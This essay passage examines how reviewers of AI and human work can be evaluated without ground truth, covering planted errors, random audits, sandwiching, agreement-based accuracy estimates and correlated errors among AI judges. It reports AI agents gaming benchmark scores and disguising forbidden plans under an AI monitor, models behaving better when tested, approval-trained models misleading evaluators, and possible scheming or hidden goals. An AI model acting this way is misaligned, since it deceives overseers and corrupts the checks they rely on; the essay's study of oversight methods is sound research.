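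In Christiano's analysis, the most damage a system can do before its training catches up with the latest data is ρ × k. Here ρ is the most damage any one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the system makes in that time. If each decision can lose at most $50 and the system makes 18,000 decisions before its training catches up, it can lose at most $900,000.

The goal is to lose no more than roughly ρ × k × √T over T decisions, compared with a well-aligned system. The average loss per decision would then shrink as T grows. But if a single decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ is so large that the limit is useless.

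By this definition, most professional review is low-stakes for the institution even when lives depend on it. A missed tumour can kill a woman, but the screening programme can still learn from the mistake and change how it reads scans. Most AI-drafted contracts and code are also low-stakes. Approving a model that could take control of its own training is high-stakes, because people might be unable to correct the model afterwards.

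Feedback is still needed when stakes are low. Christiano accepts that the best decision may depend on facts nobody learns for years. In those cases, he aims only for decisions that are as good on average as an aligned system's, given what is known at the time. He also warns that a world of low-stakes decisions could still go badly wrong in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

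Leaded petrol also did widespread harm gradually. It made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test could have shown what decades of exposure would do to people. Wentworth uses it to show that trial and error works badly when problems take decades to appear. In this case, missing feedback did enormous damage long before anyone used AI.

Even quick feedback may not help if people test for the wrong thing. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system for a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. It works perfectly and people everywhere build one, but nobody has asked whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. More tests of how well it produces power would not reveal the danger.

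Wentworth concludes that researchers should focus on situations where trial and error fails, because people would probably survive the others anyway. This is a reason to study those situations, but it isn't evidence that they are likely.

### Work that people can re-run

AI systems also have an advantage over professionals. A developer can give a model the same case 100 times, then change one detail and see whether the answer changes, while a radiologist would remember the scan. The developer can also keep the exact version of the model and a record of everything it read and wrote. If someone discovers an error a year later, the developer can look for similar ones immediately, whereas officials in Virginia had to search more than half a million paper files.

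Developers can also test models on past problems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after the model's training data ends, so that the model can't have seen the results. Researchers could try many agents and methods of reviewing their work on the same problems within weeks, while a human expert might need a whole career to build a comparable record.

Re-running a model shows only whether it gives the same answer, and it could be wrong every time. Past problems with known answers are ones somebody managed to settle, so success on them may not carry over to problems nobody can settle. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

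Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests starting with the research that people can evaluate best. The easiest research to evaluate aims to improve a number, such as a model's score for honesty. Much other alignment research resembles biology or physics, in which people interpret an experiment and can test their interpretation with another one. Mathematical methods can also help. Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Humans have a fairly weak record at this, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics show.

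Carlsmith therefore wants AI agents to do a great deal of experimental research first, including research on how to evaluate work that isn't experimental. For example, they could study models' internal workings to help people decide which models to trust with conceptual questions. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve such evaluation problems, because they want AI to do research in fields such as biology. But Carlsmith warns that their solutions may come too late for alignment, where mistakes may matter more.

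His plan still requires someone to combine the experimental results into an accurate estimate of risk, which he accepts is partly a conceptual task. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without much AI help for an AI researcher as capable as top human experts. Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to be systematically flawed at this step. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether the results show that a model is safe, even if they agreed about every experiment.

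### Letting a benchmark decide

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which reports a large test of AI agents on measurable problems, run in an Anthropic fellowship programme. They chose tasks where a benchmark rather than a human judge determines whether a solution works, because of the dangers that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

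The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, and a separate program scored the results on several benchmarks. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents had only one benchmark to work with, the improvement did not carry over to the unseen benchmark.

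Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea every time, but it was selected from about 150 attempts, and the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

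Chen and colleagues also used an AI monitor to check for cheating. It read the full record of each of 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and identified 39 cases. In most of them, an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents had disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a method that the researchers reported. No employer could inspect a human auditor's work so thoroughly. But Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, so the reviewer and the agents may have had the same blind spots. The researchers also note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

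Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their benchmark test could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods passed, although every one lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all ten were.

In another experiment, a weaker model trained a slightly stronger one, which is closer to the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% for alignment, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. But an AI auditor produced these scores, and nobody knows how well they predict behaviour in real use.

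These results are good evidence that benchmarks can replace human approval for some known, measurable faults. As Chen and colleagues say, the results don't show that agents can be trusted with research that has no benchmark. A new or rare fault may have no benchmark, and one that appears only after days of work would be slow to measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last after extensive training on other tasks.

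### Can people keep up?

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, had become more hopeful by *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work. They don't need to evaluate research by an AI system far beyond them. Experts could still read and understand what the model did because it would be at human level.

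Leike's optimism comes partly from tests in which one AI system tries to get a model to misbehave and another judges the result. Anthropic's models improved greatly by this measure between May and November 2025. He calls the measure very imperfect, but says that ordinary use and other tests also suggest improvement. He also concedes that developers are still working "on easy mode" because people can understand what models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success, but made little progress.

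The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that human-level work can still mislead people. The reading questions were well within the evaluators' abilities, and people without a time limit had agreed on the answers, but evaluators given three minutes accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. Leike's plan therefore depends on experts having enough time to check the work, as well as being able to understand it.

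Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, thinks AI may already have passed the point where human supervision alone can keep it safe. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), whose graphs illustrate his intuitions, he is encouraged that alignment has kept improving anyway. One reason is that people can use models to monitor other models, since models have shown little sign so far of scheming or colluding. If they started to, even measuring their alignment would become hard.

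Barak is less hopeful than Leike in other ways. He doesn't think current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research, and he says alignment has not improved fast enough to match the rising stakes. He expects further progress to take many rounds of experiments. Relying on repeated experiments is reasonable while people can see failures and recover from them, but it doesn't address the argument that even one undetected failure could be too many.

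Both assessments came before the break-ins by AI agents that companies disclosed later in 2026. Those incidents are evidence that the models were less well aligned than their developers wanted, though the developers could still learn from what happened.

### What carries over from professional review

The mathematics of missing feedback applies equally to professionals and AI, and the feedback experiments by Jones and colleagues used AI advisers.

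The rates at which professional errors are discovered are harder to apply to AI oversight. They depend on patients who develop symptoms, applicants who appeal and lawyers who reopen cases. An AI-written analysis may have no equivalent of these, in which case the professional rates would be too high. They would be too low for code that a company can retest every night.

A late correction is more useful to a radiologist than to an AI developer, because tumours still look much as they did two years ago, but the developer may have replaced its model since then. However, a developer can apply one correction to every copy of a model, while a hospital has to retrain its radiologists one by one.

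The table gives a rough judgement for three kinds of AI work.

| AI work | Damage from missing feedback, compared with professional review | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code and research with good tests | Probably less | People can re-run the work and correct every copy of a flaw |
| Contracts, reports and business advice | Probably somewhat more | Training on approval may hide errors, and reviewers may have little time for each output |
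| Assessment that a much more capable model is safe | Possibly far more | People may be unable to reverse a wrong approval |

The last judgement is the least certain, because it depends on whether a dangerous model would first fail in small, visible ways.

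## Can reviewers be tested on cases whose answers are known?

An institution that can't wait for ground truth can hide cases with known answers among the real work, or pay experts to check a random sample of sign-offs in full. Planted cases give reviewers plenty of artificial errors to practise on. Random checks find real errors, but they are expensive and find only a few.

### Threat images at airports

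Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so they get almost no practice at finding one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was a projected image. It also displays a message when the screener misses a projected image, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

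*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers a European airport that aimed to insert images of threats into the scans of 2.9% of bags. Over four years, 728 screeners responded to 1.2 million of these images. The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests. The odds of finding a smuggled item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their score. But the screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of planted images will probably not find 90% of real threats. The 79% also depends on what the auditors chose to smuggle and how well they hid it, and a real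 attacker might hide a bomb better.

A single screener's score is also noisy. In the first half-year, it took 93 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. That is enough for a rough comparison of groups, but a decision about someone's job requires at least 0.8. By the last half-year, even 0.7 took 189 images, because average scores had risen and screeners' scores differed less.

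The screeners may have become more skilled, or may have learned to recognise the images. The two image libraries showed about 500 items in total, and the average screener saw about 690 planted images a year, so the average screener would have seen each item roughly five times in four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise was due to familiarity. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

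### Blind tests in a Houston laboratory

Forensic laboratories have to test their analysts, but the analysts usually know they are taking a test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as routine work than on samples they knew were tests.

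The Houston Forensic Science Center began disguising tests as real cases in 2015. Quality staff, who work separately from the analysts, invent a suspect and give the case a number from the police records system. They prepare evidence with a known answer, such as blood with a measured alcohol content or a crowbar that a colleague has handled. They package it as the police would, take it to the police property room and request the analysis in the name of an officer who has agreed to this. The laboratory aims for these tests to make up about 5% of each section's work.

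By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases, and the laboratory judged all of the results satisfactory. Analysts had recognised 51 as tests, and in another 40, firearms examiners knew they were checking a colleague's conclusion. A clean record on the remaining 810 would be unlikely if the overall error rate were above about 0.4%. But most of these were blood and drug tests. Only 106 were fingerprint comparisons, so an error rate of nearly 3% is still plausible there.

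A result can also be satisfactory without being correct. In *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. They never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 (about 43%) of the 529 comparisons where the items were known to come from either the same gun or different guns. (The paper's summary gives 40.3% because it counts all 558 determinations.) When the items came from different guns, examiners answered "inconclusive" 74% of the time.

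The laboratory accepts inconclusive answers because some of the evidence was deliberately poor. However, an examiner who called every comparison inconclusive would also have had a perfect record. Two examiners also reached each result together, so the tests are weak evidence of how well one would do alone.

The people who set the test can get the answer wrong. Quality staff once submitted a sample they thought contained only cocaine, and the analyst reported methamphetamine as well. The analyst was right, because the staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

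Analysts recognised 11% of the drug tests and smaller shares in most other sections. They noticed handwriting that was too neat for a police officer, kits with consecutive case numbers, and fingerprints on parts of a crowbar that nobody would normally hold. One examiner correctly guessed that a gun was a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who spots a test and charges $1 for a wrong guess, which helps it improve the disguise. Quality staff now write more messily or with their other hand. The count of 51 leaves out tests that analysts suspected but didn't report.

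The blood samples cost nearly $29,000 in 2018, while supplies for each of the other sections cost less than $400. Staff time is probably the larger expense, since Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time people. The tests also exposed a clerical error. A supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for a fingerprint examination, so the laboratory added a third check.

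### Seeded faults in software and AI research

Software testers plant faults too. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems searched software for 63 security flaws planted by the organisers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the systems found 54 of them (86%) without human help and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about.

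Nobody knows how many real flaws the software contained, so the 18 might be nearly all of them or only a few. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed estimating the total by assuming that testers find the same share of real faults as of planted ones. If the AI systems found 86% of the real flaws, as this method assumes, there were about 21, and they missed about three. If real flaws were harder to find and they caught only 30%, there were 60, and they missed 42.

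Planted faults may well be easier to find than real ones, because somebody has to think of them first. A manager who has seen software with a missing password check can plant that flaw, but she can't plant a kind of flaw that nobody has noticed. Cases that reviewers once got wrong would make a harder test. For example, a screening programme could plant the scans from the eight cancers that the Norwegian panel judged radiologists had missed. But this test would still include only errors that somebody eventually discovered.

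Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise for AI research. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, with an agent's help, would try to find them. The results would show which types of error escape which kinds of review. Errors planted by an agent may resemble an AI system's usual mistakes more closely than errors planted by a person would. But an agent trying to deceive reviewers may produce different errors from one that is simply mistaken.

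### Why people miss rare errors

Planting errors makes them more common, which can change how well people look for them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of trials contained a target as when 50% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

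It also affects experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 as a single set. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in routine screening than in this later reading. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports the share missed in routine screening as about 30%.

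*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, but they did not become reliably worse at telling targets from other things. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true effect may be weaker than the average.

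When 99% of outputs are good, giving a reviewer feedback on whether each one was good may make her more willing to approve. She could make fewer mistakes overall, since she would reject less good work, but she would also let more bad work through.

Planted cases can counteract this, though perhaps only for the errors they contain. In experiments described in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays had one. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T and gave feedback on those, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. Other students looked for both Ts and Os, and those who were shown only planted Ts became no better at finding Os.

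In an eye-tracking experiment, the researchers planted one letter four times as often as the other. Students' hit rate in the ordinary displays rose from 68% to 76%, and they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted more often. Becker and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from expecting more targets rather than from the feedback itself.

Students searching for letters are doing a very different task from lawyers reviewing contracts. Other results are also less favourable. In an earlier experiment, bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity beyond what double screening achieves.

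An institution may therefore have to choose between measuring reviewers' usual performance and improving it. Planting errors as rarely as Evans and colleagues did leaves vigilance almost unchanged, but it takes months to collect enough results. Planting them often may keep reviewers alert, but the scores then measure their performance when errors are common. Reviewers may also start to look for planted errors instead of real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that once the machine shows that an alarm was not for a planted image, a screener may wrongly assume the bag is safe.

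### A 90% score with a 30% catch rate

In an invented example, a reviewer gets 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and her manager plants another 100 errors among them. She never rejects a correct output.

| | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 100 | 200 |
| Caught | 90 | 60 |
| Missed | 10 | 140 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% |

The manager knows every figure in the column for planted errors, but for real errors he knows only that the reviewer caught 60. If he uses Mills's method, he will assume that those 60 are 90% of the total and estimate that there were 67 real errors and seven remain, when 140 actually remain.

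More practice on planted errors could make his estimate worse. If the reviewer learns to catch 97% of them but still catches only 30% of real errors, he will conclude that only two errors remain.

Ghanem proposes a ratio for detecting this problem when one AI system checks another's work, and it applies equally well here. The ratio is the reviewer's miss rate on real errors divided by her miss rate on errors that someone planted independently. Here that is 70% divided by 10%, or 7. A ratio of 1 would mean that the planted errors were as hard to catch as the real ones. Ghanem's paper reports no measurements of the ratio. To calculate it, the manager needs a sample of the real errors his reviewer missed, because the ones she catches aren't enough.

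A low score would be easier to interpret than a high one. If a reviewer caught only 40% of planted errors that were at least as obvious as real ones, that alone would be good reason to worry about her work.

### Checking random sign-offs in full

To find the errors she missed, the manager can pick some of her approvals at random and pay experts to check them completely. He should choose them after she has signed off, so she cannot take extra care with them.

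Reliable checks reveal every false approval in the sample, while a record without complaints can miss some. To claim with 95% confidence that a reviewer's false-approval rate is below 1%, an auditor therefore needs about 300 checks without an error (exactly 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%).

The table shows what this costs if each check takes an expert one day and the expert works 220 days a year.

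| False-approval rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Time for one expert |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About 3 months |
| 1% | 299 | About 16 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Nearly 14 years |

Five experts could finish 299 checks in about three months, but at $1,000 a day each, the checks would still cost $299,000. A reviewer who signs off 200 outputs a day gets through 299 in a day and a half. If the developer replaces the model every few months, the result may be out of date by the time it is ready.

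A good reviewer can also easily fail. Someone whose true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting 299 clean results. If the manager allows one error, he needs about 475 checks to make the same claim, and if he allows two, he needs about 630. A company can save money by spreading 299 checks over a team of ten, but the result then describes only the team's average, and one member could be much worse.

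The experts must also be able to recognise the errors. If they miss 30% of them, 299 checks that find no errors rule out only error rates above about 1.4%.

Random checks are good at exposing a misleading score. The reviewer in the example approved 9,940 of the original outputs, 140 of them wrong. If only seven were wrong, as the manager estimated, 299 random checks would probably find no errors. At the true rate of 1.4%, they would find about four, and the chance of finding none is about 1%.

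But she would have just four mistakes to learn from after 299 days of expert work, whereas the manager can plant 100 in a week. It may make sense to use planted errors for practice and random checks to see whether the practice is working.

### Work that only experts can judge

Some AI output is too hard for its reviewers to judge, so a random check would need better experts. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested a way to study this problem in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Scalable oversight means methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them. The test, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed earlier, is called sandwiching because the AI system's ability lies between that of two groups of people.

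Researchers choose a task that the system does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use the system to get the best answers they can, without help from the experts. Afterwards, the researchers compare the non-experts' answers with the experts'. The non-experts are in the position everyone might be in with a more capable system, except that here the researchers can check their answers.

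In Bowman and colleagues' experiments, people answered exam questions on many subjects and questions about texts too long to read in the time they had. When they could chat with a language model that often made mistakes, they did clearly better than they had alone, and better than the model did by itself.

Later experiments with known answers have been less encouraging. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from a model after it had trained on human approval. Jones and colleagues found that even students who got feedback did no better after talking to an AI adviser told to argue for a given answer, true or false. Neither team set out to repeat Bowman's test, but the results suggest that an assistant helps non-experts only if its developers have not rewarded it for persuading them or told it to.

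Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to use sandwiching on hard-to-supervise tasks to test whether an oversight method brings non-experts closer to the expert answer. This works only on tasks where the experts are reliable. If experts on research strategy disagree with one another, a non-expert who agrees with one of them may still be wrong.

Research finished after the model's training data ends also provides known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes, drafts and code from partway through such a project and seeing how well it continues the work. Researchers could also have non-experts work with agents on the same problem, and compare different ways of organising the review. Kirgis and colleagues did something similar with their two unpublished papers.

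The supply of finished research that a model has not seen in training is limited. If a model's training data ends in June and a developer tests it in October, only four months of new results are available. More new results are available for older models, but those models are weaker. Finished papers are also not always correct, so an agent that reaches a different conclusion may be right.

### Carrying results over to work nobody can check

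All these tests use questions that somebody can answer, but the greatest worry is about questions beyond anyone's ability to answer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot directly measure whether success on the tests carries over to those harder questions, because they would have to judge the answers.

The airport study is somewhat encouraging. Screeners' scores on planted images helped predict who would do better with real items, though they overstated how well everyone would do. Scores on checkable work might likewise show which reviewer or method is better but underestimate the error rate. The letter experiments are more worrying, because practice with one target did not improve performance on another in the same display. In both cases, researchers learned whether performance on one task carried over to the other only because they could check both.

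A developer could test a review method on problems that take an expert an hour to check, then a week, then two months. If reviewers get 95%, 92% and 90% right, the developer might reasonably expect the method to work on problems that would take a year to check, but not if they get 95%, 80% and 60%. This is only a partial test, because problems that nobody can check may differ in kind as well as in difficulty. They might depend on judgement, while the problems that take an hour to check have clear answers.

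Professions routinely accept a gap between the cases they test people on and the cases those people later handle. A medical student passes an exam on cases with known answers and then treats patients whose diagnoses nobody will ever verify. This seems reasonable because the exam cases resemble the patients, and because other doctors have already moved from the same kind of exam to practice.

Neither reason is sure to hold for a much more capable AI model. Researchers can train a model to hide a goal and then test whether reviewers find it, and they will know the answer because they chose the goal. But a model that learned to hide a goal without anyone intending it might do so in a way the researchers never thought to train into their test model.

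## Can agreement, consistency checks or proofs replace an outcome?

Planted cases and random checks work only if somebody can establish the right answer. When nobody can, an institution can still compare reviewers' answers, look for contradictions, ask specialists about the parts they know, or demand a proof. These methods can find errors, but each depends on an assumption, and several of those assumptions can be checked only against ground truth.

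### Working out accuracy from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how often doctors are wrong without knowing the right answer for any patient. The method starts by treating the majority's answer in each case as correct and calculating how often each doctor disagrees with it. It then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to the doctors who seem more accurate, and uses the new answers to update each doctor's error rate. These two steps repeat until the results settle.

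A simplified example shows why agreement contains this information. Three reviewers judge the same outputs, and each is as accurate on good outputs as on bad ones. A and B agree on 74% of outputs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Call a reviewer's margin over guessing 2 × accuracy − 1, so that someone who is right 90% of the time has a margin of 0.8. If two reviewers' errors are unrelated, multiplying their margins gives 2 × agreement − 1:

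A × B = 0.48, A × C = 0.32, B × C = 0.24

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives A² = 0.64, so A's margin is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for B and 70% for C. These agreement rates would also fit reviewers who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the method has to assume that reviewers do better than guessing.

It also has to assume that their errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose B and C trained together and tend to make the same mistakes. They are no more accurate than before, but they now agree on 80% of outputs.

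| Reviewer | Actual accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The best reviewer now looks like the worst. An employer who trusted these estimates might send A to B for retraining.

Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two reviewers can be enough to work out error rates if both review two piles of work with different shares of bad items. Each pile gives three separate figures: how often both approve, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. The six figures are just enough to work out six unknowns, which are two error rates for each reviewer and the share of bad work in each pile, so none are left to test whether the reviewers' errors are independent.

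Adding reviewers provides extra data on how often they agree, and an unusual pattern in that data may reveal that two of them make the same mistakes. But adding reviewers cannot expose a mistake that all of them make, because they agree on it just as they would on a right answer.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate how many errors reviewers have missed. Suppose two reviewers separately check the same report and each finds 60 errors, 45 of which both found. The second reviewer found 45 of the first reviewer's 60, or 75%. If she also found 75% of all the errors, there are 60 / 0.75 = 80. Together they found 60 + 60 − 45 = 75, leaving five that neither found.

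If the report contains another 20 errors that neither reviewer could have spotted, 25 remain undetected, but the reviewers would still have found 60 each, with 45 in common.

The estimate can be just as wrong even when every error can be found. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of the report's 50 easy errors and a 30% chance of finding each of its 50 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 45 easy errors and 15 hard ones, again 60 in total, and about 45 of those are found by both. The reviewers work independently, but both find mostly easy errors, so their overlap is misleadingly large.

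| What the report contains | Errors found by at least one reviewer | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 80 errors, all equally hard to find | 75 | 5 |
| The same 80, and 20 that neither reviewer can see | 75 | 25 |
| 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones | 75 | 25 |

Even if the estimate is wrong, each reviewer has 15 real errors that she missed and her colleague caught. She can study them without waiting for an outcome.

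### Language models make the same mistakes

Replacing the two reviewers with several AI models would be cheap, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

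Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Some of the overlap among accurate models could come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both gave the right answer would be marked as sharing an error.

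*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that allows for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that make similar mistakes to their own. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged that a smaller Qwen model had answered 71% of questions correctly and a Llama model from Meta 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, with 51% right against the smaller Qwen model's 41%, so a developer who used this judge to choose between them would have picked the worse one.

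Both studies mostly used multiple-choice tests, and their models are now old, but more recent work suggests that the problem remains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven.

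A standard formula converts such overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

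The panel got 72.0% of the pairs right, and its best member got 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94% by majority vote. Dawid and Skene's method and other ways of weighting votes closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when they could use the correct answers. But Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and the majority's answer on those pairs may be doubtful.

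In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), the judges included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. They correctly picked the better of two responses 91 to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 5% of items, instead of 0.6% if their errors were independent.

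Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, on one of the two datasets, a majority vote of just the three models from different companies was more accurate (93.3%) than that of the enlarged panel (91.5%). A panel can therefore become more varied without becoming more accurate. Hossain and colleagues sensibly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure which mistakes judges share, but this requires somebody to know some of the answers.

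### Rewarding reviewers for agreeing

Economists have studied how to reward people for honest reports that nobody can verify. In peer prediction, a reviewer's pay depends on how well her report predicts a colleague's. If both have looked carefully and the colleague reports honestly, she should earn the most by being honest too, because the quality of the work influences both reports. But the two could earn just as much by both flagging every contract longer than 50 pages, because their pay doesn't depend on why one report predicts the other.

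A related method can sometimes overrule a mistaken majority. Dražen Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how many others would say yes. Most people wrongly said yes. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg still expected most others to say yes, so "no" was more popular than people predicted, and the method selected it. The method only works if some people know the right answer and realise that others don't. If every reviewer misses the same error, nobody will predict that the others are wrong.

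### Answers that contradict each other

Logic can show that something is wrong without anyone knowing the right answer. Suppose an AI system forecasts a 40% chance that a city will run short of water by 2040 and a 30% chance that it will by 2047. Any shortage by 2040 is also a shortage by 2047, so at least one forecast must be wrong.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used such rules to test a chess program that plays far better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Yet doing so sometimes changed the program's estimate of a player's chance of winning, by as much as 69 percentage points. Large changes were rare, with the evaluation shifting by more than a quarter of the full scale in about 0.09% of 200,000 random positions of this type. A beginner could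 recognise these errors, even though no human could have said what the correct evaluation was.

The same researchers found that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, sometimes granted bail to a defendant only after they added a crime to the person's record. In chess, they found up to nine times more failures by searching for positions where a model contradicted itself than by testing positions at random. A determined tester may therefore still find contradictions in a model that has passed a few hundred random checks.

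Consistency checks have an advantage over agreement because people can verify the consistency rule by reasoning about it. But they put only a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose a company asks an AI system 1,000 yes-or-no questions, then asks each again in different words, and the system contradicts itself on 60 of them. One answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 60 of the 2,000 answers (3%) are wrong. The other 940 pairs could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 97%.

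A manager can test human reviewers this way too, by sending them the same output again a few months later. If a reviewer approves it once and rejects it once, one of those decisions was a mistake. The reviewer won't know which, but she can look at the output again and work out why she changed her mind.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Contradictions could still be useful for comparing AI systems if the more consistent ones were also more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on questions that had been resolved, but only after the models' training data ended. They measured inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, if a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win, a gambler could sell the forecaster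 a ticket on each party for 60 cents, promising to pay $1 if that party wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

Ten consistency checks varied widely in how closely they tracked forecasting error. One of the best compared three forecasts. If there is a 50% chance that a bill passes, and a 60% chance that taxes rise if it does, there should be a 30% chance that both happen. Models that broke this rule more badly tended to make worse forecasts, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Another check tested whether the chances of an event and its opposite added up to 100%. Its correlation with forecasting error was 0.60 on the prediction-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where less consistent models tended to forecast better.

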